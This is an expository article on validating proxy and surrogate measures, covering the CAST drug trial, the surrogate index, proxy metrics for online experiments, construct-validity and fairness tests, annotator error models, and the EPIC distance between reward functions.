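Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these are a risk factor for cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether doing so saved lives. The researchers first gave patients a drug openly and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so they knew that the drugs worked on the proxy.

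They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Disturbed heart rhythms, which doctors had hoped to prevent deaths from, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but excess deaths ended that part early too, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

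Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes. In an invented example, heart damage causes both extra beats and deaths, and the beats themselves are harmless. Drugs A and B both remove 80% of the extra beats. Drug A has no other effect, but drug B is toxic and doubles the death rate.

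| Heart damage | Extra beats an hour, untreated | Extra beats an hour, either drug | Deaths per 100, untreated | Deaths per 100, drug A | Deaths per 100, drug B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Severe | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Patients with more extra beats die more often, whatever their treatment, yet drug A prevents no deaths and drug B causes some. Among untreated patients, deaths per 100 are exactly a fifth of the beats per hour, so someone relying on this pattern would wrongly expect either drug to cut deaths by 80%. The correlation is misleading because it compares different people. Those with few extra beats also have healthier hearts, whereas the drugs reduce the beats without repairing the heart.

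In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that excludes such cases. Let $W$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate, $X$ the patient's background characteristics and $Y$ the outcome. Prentice's criterion is

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X,$$

which means that among patients with the same surrogate value and background, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help to predict the outcome. If doctors haven't measured heart damage, both drugs in the example fail. At 10 extra beats an hour, 2 in 100 untreated patients die, compared with 10 on drug A and 20 on drug B. Adjusting for heart damage would solve the problem for drug A but not for drug B, because drug B's harm doesn't pass through the extra beats.

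A treatment can improve a surrogate that itself improves the outcome, yet still make the outcome worse. The statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia defined the surrogate paradox for this case in 2007, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). Suppose a treatment raises a surrogate by 3 points in half of all patients, for whom each point adds one month of life, and lowers it by 1 point in the other half, for whom each point adds five months. The first half gain three months and the second half lose five, so the treatment shortens lives by an average of one month, even though it raises the surrogate by an average of 1 point and each point adds an average of three months.

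*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes, with and without the treatment.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not only its average.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people do better than untreated ones.

Researchers can check early whether a treatment shifts the surrogate. But they can't compare outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value, because the outcomes for a new treatment aren't available yet.

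### The surrogate index

A single surrogate rarely captures everything that a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses an experiment that has measured only short-term outcomes, along with separate data on other people whose short-term and long-term outcomes are both known. It has three steps:

1. Using the separate data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term outcomes and background characteristics.
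2. Apply the model to each person in the experiment. The prediction is that person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

With a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each short-term outcome by that outcome's coefficient and adding the results. If a teaching programme raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each maths point predicts $100 of later annual earnings and each reading point $50, the estimated effect on earnings is $500 a year.

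The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The short-term outcomes must satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in both data sets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial had followed 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes, fitted the predictive model on 13,725 people from three other places, and tried to recover the nine-year effect from the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far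 will last for all nine years.

| Quarters of data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) | Standard error of the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was more than 80% too high. With only one quarter, the index missed that result by almost 18 standard errors, which don't account for false assumptions. Nobody could have known from the short-term data alone that six quarters were enough and one was not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, for use on similar programmes.

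Clickbait adverts show how the index can fail. If people who click on informative adverts often buy the product, the model learns that clicks predict purchases. When a clickbait advert then attracts many clicks, the index predicts sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as another surrogate should reduce the error.

Missing background information can bias the index even when the short-term outcomes carry the treatment's whole effect. For example, people with a lot of free time use an online service more this week and are more likely to be using it next year, so part of the link between this week's use and next year's comes from free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index then overestimates long-term effects. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome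 can take any value and nothing limits how badly Prentice's criterion fails, the data can't rule out any long-term effect, however large.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates of a treatment's effect made with the index after one month were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Policies based on the index also performed about as well as those based on the actual outcomes. But according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), that comparison had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

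### Comparing effects across past experiments

Online companies can check proxies more directly because they run so many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 A/B tests a year, and that most tests last a few weeks or less. The companies care about a long-term result, often called the north star, such as the number of daily users six months later. If some past tests ran long enough to measure it, analysts can compare each test's effect on the proxy with its effect on the north star. This compares treatments instead of people, and because each test assigns users at random, any difference in free time between its groups is due to chance.

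At a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a precision of 79% for launch decisions from the same research, which means that the later data did not support about a fifth of the launches favoured by the early data. The two figures are compatible if most tests show no clear effect at either time.

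The known reversals often involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped sending notifications that were less relevant, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. The experts think published work overstates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting stories. But systematic public evidence is scarce, so their impression is hard to check.

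Chance can make a proxy look better than it is, even in randomised tests. If the treatment group happens to contain slightly more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the north star will look higher, although the treatment did nothing. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate the problem with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the north star each have a variance of 0.01 across tests and a correlation of 0.2. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 0.02, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the estimated effects is therefore

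$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.02}{0.01 + 0.02} = 0.53.$$

Running more tests of the same size would only make an analyst more confident in this wrong number. Larger tests would help, because noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users. Analysts can also estimate the noise from differences between users within each test and subtract it. Or they can split each test's users at random into two halves, which get the same treatment but have independent noise, and compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the north star in the other.

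Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used a version of splitting to choose a rule for launching changes at Netflix. In each of 123 past tests, they applied a rule to most of the users to pick a winner, then used the remaining users to measure how much that winner improved the north star. One new rule would have increased total gains by an estimated 33%, though the p-values of 0.07 to 0.09 leave some doubt. Without splitting, this rule had looked far better than a simpler one based on the new proxy alone, but with splitting the two were about equally good.

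### Sample size and sensitivity

Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new test and the true effect on the north star. Let $\Delta^N$ and $\Delta^P$ be the true effects on the north star and the proxy, $\hat\Delta^P$ the estimated effect on the proxy, and $\Xi$ the variance of the noise in that estimate. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^N, \hat\Delta^P) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi / \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^P)}}.$$

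The numerator measures how strongly the true effects on the proxy and the north star are correlated. The denominator grows as the noise increases relative to how much tests typically move the proxy. The best proxy depends on the size of the test because $\Xi$ is inversely proportional to the number of users. For example, suppose true effects on return visits have a correlation of 0.9 with those on the north star, but in a test with a million users the noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects. For clicks, the correlation is only 0.5, but the noise variance is 0.56 times the variance of the true effects.

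| Users in the test | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 100 million | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the smallest test, and return visits are better in the other two.

A weighted average of several proxies can do better than any one of them. Finding the best weights is mathematically the same as finding the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, where each proxy's covariance with the north star takes the place of an asset's expected return. Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 tests of a recommendation system to build a weighted average of three proxies. Its quality on held-out tests was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Even 0.30 is fairly low. If effects are normal with mean zero, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect only about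 60% of the time, though many of the errors will be on effects close to zero.

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) measures sensitivity and directionality separately. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric shows a statistically significant effect, and directionality is its correlation with the long-term north star metric. Among 70 metrics from over 300 tests, the more sensitive ones tended to have lower correlations. The researchers divided sensitivity into narrow bands and searched each band for the weighted average of metrics with the highest correlation. The results approximate a Pareto front, a set of proxies that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. The team then chooses one on statistical and business grounds.

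Zito and colleagues tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy detected this 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction, although they have seen this in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. The main weakness is that "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the results don't show whether the proxy predicts anything a year ahead.

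### Long-term holdback groups

Checks on individual experiments can also miss the combined effect of many changes launched on the basis of the same proxy. To measure this effect, a company can withhold all of these changes from a small random group of users and compare the group's north star with everyone else's much later. Suppose the proxy predicted that each of 50 launches would increase daily users by 0.1%, or about 5% in total, but the other users are only 1% more active than the holdback group. The launches have then delivered about a fifth of the predicted gain. Zito and colleagues call such cumulative holdbacks the best tool they have found for validating proxies. They also refit their proxy every five to six months.

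Facebook used a related design to test the parts of its ranking formula that demote low-quality content such as clickbait. It removed some of these parts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have supported removing these parts for everyone.

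Holdbacks require engineers to maintain an old version of the product, and some users miss out on improvements. It is also hard to tell which change caused a difference, because companies often keep adding changes while the comparison is running.

### Two validation tools from 2026

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to validate proxies. The software checks whether the cases with known outcomes represent the whole population, whether the proxy tracks the outcome for individuals, whether it gives the same overall estimate as the outcome, and whether the relationship is stable across experiments or periods. Four of the paper's six applications ended with a usable proxy, and the other two ended with every candidate rejected.

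One of the successes was a model that a Meta team trained to predict revenue lost to customers who don't pay. The final figure takes more than 60 days to arrive. The predictions were imprecise for individual customers, but across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects and had the same sign in 23 cases. (Darmon and colleagues altered the published numbers slightly for confidentiality.) The team now uses the proxy to judge the direction of an effect in about 300 experiments a year and waits for the final figures when it needs the exact size. Four mismatched signs out of 27 is a lot for a proxy used to judge direction, although noise in the final figures may explain some of them.

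In one of the rejected cases, Meta wanted to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but their sample came from a queue that contained far too many suspicious accounts. Scams made up 31.9% of the sample, but only an estimated 3.0% after reweighting to match the population. That estimate is itself uncertain because a few accounts carried much of the total weight. The candidate proxies were a larger human review and two language-model classifiers, and the reweighted data showed that they detected only 17% to 32% of scams. The team rejected all three and began work on a combined proxy. Darmon and colleagues say that in several applications the software's main contribution was to rule out proxies that teams would otherwise have used.

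Amudala's PROXIMA measures directional accuracy, the share of experiments in which the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction. It also adds a check on subgroups, the fragility rate, which is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves opposite to the overall long-term outcome. This check could reveal cases like the treatment that raised a surrogate in half of the patients and lowered it in the other half.

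| Data | Simulated experiments | Directional accuracy | Fragility rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteo (advertising) | 50 | 100% | 13% |
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 30 | 97% | 68% |

These accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. The 50 Criteo experiments are random pieces of a single advertising trial, so the treatment is always the same, and the long-term effect was positive in every piece. In the KuaiRec data it was positive in 29 of 30. Launching every time, without using a proxy, would therefore also have scored 100% and 97%. The fragility rate is also hard to interpret, because it compares a segment's proxy with the long-term effect on all users. If a treatment harms a segment and the proxy correctly shows this, the segment still counts as fragile. Some signs will also differ by chance in small segments.

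### Changes that past experiments don't cover

All of these methods assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that the experts generally agreed a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiments, so an index built from tests of notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. One participant described how targeting a proxy can make it unreliable. Suppose past tests show that users who are active after 7 days tend to still be active after 60 days. A team could then send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise the proxy without giving users a reason to stay.

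Companies also rarely learn the long-term effects of very harmful changes, because they quickly stop tests that are clearly going badly. A system that optimises the proxy automatically is especially likely to leave the tested range. If past changes moved the proxy by at most 2% and a new system moves it by 20%, the old tests provide very little evidence about what will happen to the north star.

Evidence against a surrogate also applies only to a limited range of cases. CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack within the previous two years, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's results to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

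An investor saving for retirement has far fewer past cases to learn from than an online company. A century of market data contains only five separate 20-year periods. Darmon and colleagues consider checks of a relationship's stability unreliable with fewer than five past cases, and say the estimates typically become stable with ten or more.

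## Checking what a proxy measures when no true outcome is available

No later event reveals a patient's medical need, an applicant's merit or an answer's helpfulness. Psychologists have the same problem with most of what they study, including intelligence and depression. They call such concepts constructs, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to test measures of them. Jacobs and Wallach later brought this approach to machine learning.

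The researcher defines the construct, predicts what a good measure of it should and shouldn't correlate with, and tests those predictions. For example, a good measure of medical need should be higher for patients with worse blood test results. Among equally sick patients, it should not depend on the quality of their insurance.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. For example, a depression questionnaire should agree with a clinician's interview about depression. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not measure constructs it isn't meant to. The same questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than depression, even though the two often occur together.

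In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking what a measure captures by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. If a depression questionnaire correlates at 0.55 with a depression interview but at 0.70 with an anxiety questionnaire, it may mostly record general distress or people's habits in filling out forms.

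A failed prediction counts against the proxy, although the theory or the measure used for comparison may be wrong instead. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for the proxy, because a wrong proxy can pass many tests. For example, medical costs generally rise with illness, so they would agree with most other measures of need.

Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are merely hard to record, such as health needs, which require a detailed assessment. When a construct is merely hard to record, assessing even a small sample of people directly is probably more useful than any indirect check.

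### A test for discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more "permissible" proxies, reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an "impermissible" one that the model should not predict. For a law school, the permissible proxies might be grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible one might be race. The test requires every proxy to be a yes-or-no outcome.

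Let $L_{\tilde Y}$ be the model's loss on the impermissible proxy and $L_{Y_j}$ its loss on permissible proxy $j$. The null hypothesis is that the model fails:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\tilde Y}] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for at least one } j.$$

The alternative is that the model predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. The test has four steps:

1. On separate data, fit a curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This recalibration puts the comparison on what the score reveals about each outcome, whatever the score was originally meant to predict.
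2. For each person, compute the loss on every outcome.
3. With one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. With several, rank the losses within each person from smallest to largest and average the impermissible proxy's rank.
4. For the version with ranks, shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how high the average rank would be by chance. The model passes if the actual average is significantly higher.

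Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The test ranked the loss for gender or race among the losses for three permissible proxies, so the average rank would be 2.5 by chance. The model passed easily for gender, which had the largest of the four losses for 45.7% of people and the smallest for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which had the smallest loss for 91% of people. A second model, trained to make race hard for an adversary to detect, also failed.

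The race result is less informative than it looks because 93% of people in these data are white. A score that is the same for everyone would have an average log loss of 0.25 on race, compared with 0.69 on an outcome that splits people in half, such as above-median grades. With that score, race would have the smallest or second-smallest loss for 93% of people, so a score containing no information would fail this test. Recalibration doesn't remove the problem, and without it both models would have passed.

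The first model's AUC is better evidence against it. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random person with an outcome above a random person without it. It doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, and random ranking would give 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.89 for being white but only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. The second model's scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, lower than their correlation with any permissible proxy, so that model's failure may well be an artefact.

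Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, with rearrest within two years as the only permissible proxy. COMPAS failed when the impermissible proxy was being under 25. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so the score may do little more than identify young defendants. People under 25 are a minority in these data, so the problem with lopsided outcomes probably affects this result too. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that Coston used to allow for running two tests.

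Coston treats a failure as inconclusive because the sample may have been too small. A small sample could plausibly explain the p-value of 0.0255, but not the p-values near 1 for race at the law school and for age in COMPAS, which are strong evidence in the opposite direction.

Passing the test also proves little. The test checks only the impermissible proxy that the analyst named, and it assumes that the permissible ones are acceptable. If police arrest some groups more readily than others, a model could pass by predicting those arrests accurately. A model can also pass the version with several proxies without satisfying its stated hypothesis. If a model always predicted race less accurately than both kinds of grades but more accurately than bar passage, race would have an average rank of 3 and the model would pass.

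### Comparing candidate labels

Designers can also train a model on each plausible label and compare the people the models select. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* with the public, partly synthetic version of the health-cost data. Like Obermeyer and colleagues, they used total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels and found that the choice of label greatly changed how many of the selected patients were Black.

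Watson-Daniels and colleagues then considered every weighted average of the three predictions. For example, a programme might have two places, and three patients whose predicted cost and illness are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2.5, 2.5). The third patient gets a place whatever the weights. The first gets the other place if cost has more than half the weight, and otherwise the second does. The researchers call cases like the third patient's stable, because the decision doesn't depend on a choice of weights that people might dispute.

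In the health data, a sizeable group of patients was stable, but changing the weights on the labels altered the selection much more than switching between almost equally accurate models of a single label. Designers can use this comparison to see how much the selection depends on the label and which patients are affected, but not to determine which label is right. If nearly everyone selected is stable, they may not need to decide which label is right.

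Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compared the same three labels without looking at who would be selected, using only 1,024 patients, balanced by race. For each label, they trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct data from two groups, high-risk Black patients and high-risk White patients. They estimated how many patients the network needed to learn each group from how quickly its error fell as it saw more patients. Similar estimates for the two groups suggest that the label picks out similar kinds of patients in both.

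With total costs as the label, the estimates differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.4. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). These results agree with the earlier evidence against using cost as the label. Because the sample is small, the method takes little work to run before building a full model.

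Similarity between groups does not establish that a label is valid. A label that picked out patients of similar ages in both groups might do well on this measure without measuring need, and a valid label might do badly if the sickest patients in the two groups have different illnesses.

### Varying the assumed link

Sensitivity analysis determines how far a proxy would have to differ from the construct it stands for to overturn a conclusion drawn from the proxy. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied this method to rearrest as a proxy for reoffending in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes their work as one of the earliest uses of the method in research on fair machine learning.

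Their parameter $\alpha$ is the share of a group who reoffended but were not caught. For simplicity, they assume that police make no wrongful arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete, so $\alpha$ in effect measures how much more reoffending goes unrecorded among white defendants.

Suppose police rearrest 40 out of 100 white defendants, and a risk tool had rated 19 of those 40 as low risk. The tool's false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it rated low risk, appears to be 48%. Now suppose another 12 reoffended without being caught. If the tool had rated all 12 low risk, the true rate is 31/52, or 60%. If it had rated them all high risk, the true rate is 19/52, or 37%. In general,

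$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha} \;\le\; \mathrm{FNR}^* \;\le\; \frac{p_{10}+\alpha}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha},$$

where $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ are the shares of defendants who were rearrested after a low-risk and a high-risk rating. More arrest records would estimate $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ more precisely, but they wouldn't narrow the gap that $\alpha$ creates.

Fogliato and colleagues used this approach to reexamine COMPAS. Its scores appear well calibrated by race when judged by rearrest. But 20 uncaught white reoffenders would overturn this finding if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. If the uncaught reoffenders at each score could number at most a tenth of the recorded ones, it would take 30.

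The researchers also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. That finding could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would mean that 6.9% of white reoffenders were missing from the records.

These numbers are for the most damaging arrangement of the missing cases, which may be unlikely. The method also produces wide ranges. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is 0.69 when measured against rearrest. If $\alpha$ is 0.12, which would make reoffending equally common in both groups, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

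Judging which values of $\alpha$ are realistic requires outside evidence. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that differences in policing matter much less there. Conclusions based on rearrests for violent crime are therefore probably more reliable than those based on all rearrests.

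### Human labels as measurements

When designers ask people to judge merit or helpfulness directly, the answers are measurements too, and their errors may have a structure. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error caused by the item (such as an ambiguous sentence), $\rho_i$ is annotator $i$'s lasting tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a temporary lapse, perhaps from tiredness. For yes-or-no labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct answer. If people can reasonably disagree about what is true, $\mu_j$ becomes $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s stable interpretation of the item.

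The right remedy depends on which term is large. Clearer instructions help with ambiguous items, and training helps with unreliable annotators. But if $\delta_{ij}$ is large, averaging the labels discards real differences of opinion.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations made sense. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. This figure is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotators' own labelling patterns. When a label counted as an error if its annotator no longer accepted it, error rates varied a lot between annotators but hardly at all between pairs.

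The evidence is mixed for Chew and colleagues' conclusion that the annotators had different but consistent interpretations. By their own criterion, if this were so, differences between labellers and between labeller–judge pairs should be much larger than differences between items. In the data on whether annotators accepted each other's labels, the variances were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strict the annotators were as judges. Four annotators are also too few to show much about how annotators vary in general.

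The main limitation in validating a proxy is that labels alone can't separate $\mu_j$ from $\beta_j$, because adding a point to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every label unchanged. The consensus may therefore include a shared bias, such as the one towards flattering answers. Developers could run a discriminant check for this bias by adding flattery to an answer without changing its content and seeing whether its ratings rise.

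### Agreement based on the same text

Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods also applies to automated scores for language models. Developers often use these scores to decide which cases to send to a stronger model, and validate them against an easily computed label such as a keyword match. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied cases where the score and the label come from the same stretch of text.

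One score was meant to detect cases where one of two models refused a request and the other didn't. It measured how different their answers were, using only the first 50 characters of each. Its AUC was 0.985 against a keyword rule applied to the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against judgements of the complete answers. One of the models tended to open with a stock phrase about its thinking process, even when it went on to refuse. Both the score and the keyword rule counted that opening as disagreement between the models.

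In a more controlled experiment, Weon and Kang used 2,000 questions with known answers. The proxy label was whether the text contained the expected answer, and they varied how much text the score and the label could use. The score agreed most strongly with the proxy label at 50 characters, where it was least valid and predicted correctness no better than chance. Its AUC at that length was 0.184 higher for the proxy label than for correctness. With 120 characters or more, the difference was never above 0.045.

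To find out how much of the agreement came from the shared text, they applied the same rule only to the text after the first 50 characters. The score still predicted the resulting label with an AUC of 0.634, so the shared text explained only part of the agreement. The openings also helped predict whether the expected answer would appear later, but not whether the model's answer was correct.

The audit is often inconclusive. Of the 20 settings Weon and Kang examined, 13 were undecided, for instance because there were too few positive cases or too little text left after the scored part. Five raised no flag, one got a caution, and in one the score showed no ability to predict the construct. All 20 involved the same two models, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. Outside researchers can rarely repeat the audit on published work because it requires the models' full outputs. None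 of the studies on routing cases between models that Weon and Kang sampled had released these outputs.

### Valid for what?

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the health-cost algorithm, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use, even though it is a poor stand-in for need.

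But this checks cost as a measure of health care use, and the algorithm's purpose was to find patients in need. If cost measured need, equally sick patients should have equal costs, and they don't. A proxy is valid only for a stated purpose. Adebamowo and colleagues themselves accept this, since they hold that the same data can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. For example, a hospital planning next year's budget could reasonably train a model on cost.

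Part of their objection still holds, because checking validity means taking the construct as given. Even if a set of ratings measured users' satisfaction with a chatbot perfectly, people could still disagree about whether satisfying users should be the chatbot's goal.

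## Examining a reward function before training on it

Developers usually test a reward function by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and the result can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward function can fail the test because training went wrong, and a bad one can pass because its faults don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward function passes. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent will go to C, the state the user ranked worst.

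Designers can avoid some of these problems by studying the reward function directly, without training anything.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two reward functions can look very different and still have the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number obviously changes nothing. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which designers use to give an agent hints along the way. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and replaces the reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

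$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

For example, a robot walks from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal. It earns 10 for reaching the goal, where the task ends. The designer sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 and gives the halfway point a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

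| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Stay halfway | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Halfway to goal | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped ones. Stopping halfway forever is worth 0 under both, because the small penalties eventually cancel the 4.5. A plain bonus of 4.5 for every step that ends at the halfway point would make stopping there worth 45 and walking on to the goal only 13.5. Marklund and colleagues give an example of this problem, in which an agent never leaves a promising state.

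The shaping terms along any path cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's potential, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and others that any other kind of added reward will change the best policy for some environment and original reward.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues use this equivalence to define a distance between reward functions, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Computing it takes three steps:

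1. Canonicalise both reward functions, which means removing any potential shaping. The canonical reward is
$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$
where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers $r(s,a,s')$, but it lowers the subtracted average $r(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the change cancels.
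2. Normalise the results by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Both are computed over a chosen sample of moves, the coverage distribution.
3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two over the same sample. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exact opposites 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for $r_B$ instead of the best policy for $r_A$, its loss as measured by $r_A$ is at most

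$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r_A\rVert}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r_A, r_B),$$

where $\lVert r_A\rVert$ measures the typical size of the rewards. The constant $K$ is large if either best policy often makes moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound also applies to environments that nobody has tested, as long as the coverage distribution includes the moves that matter there.

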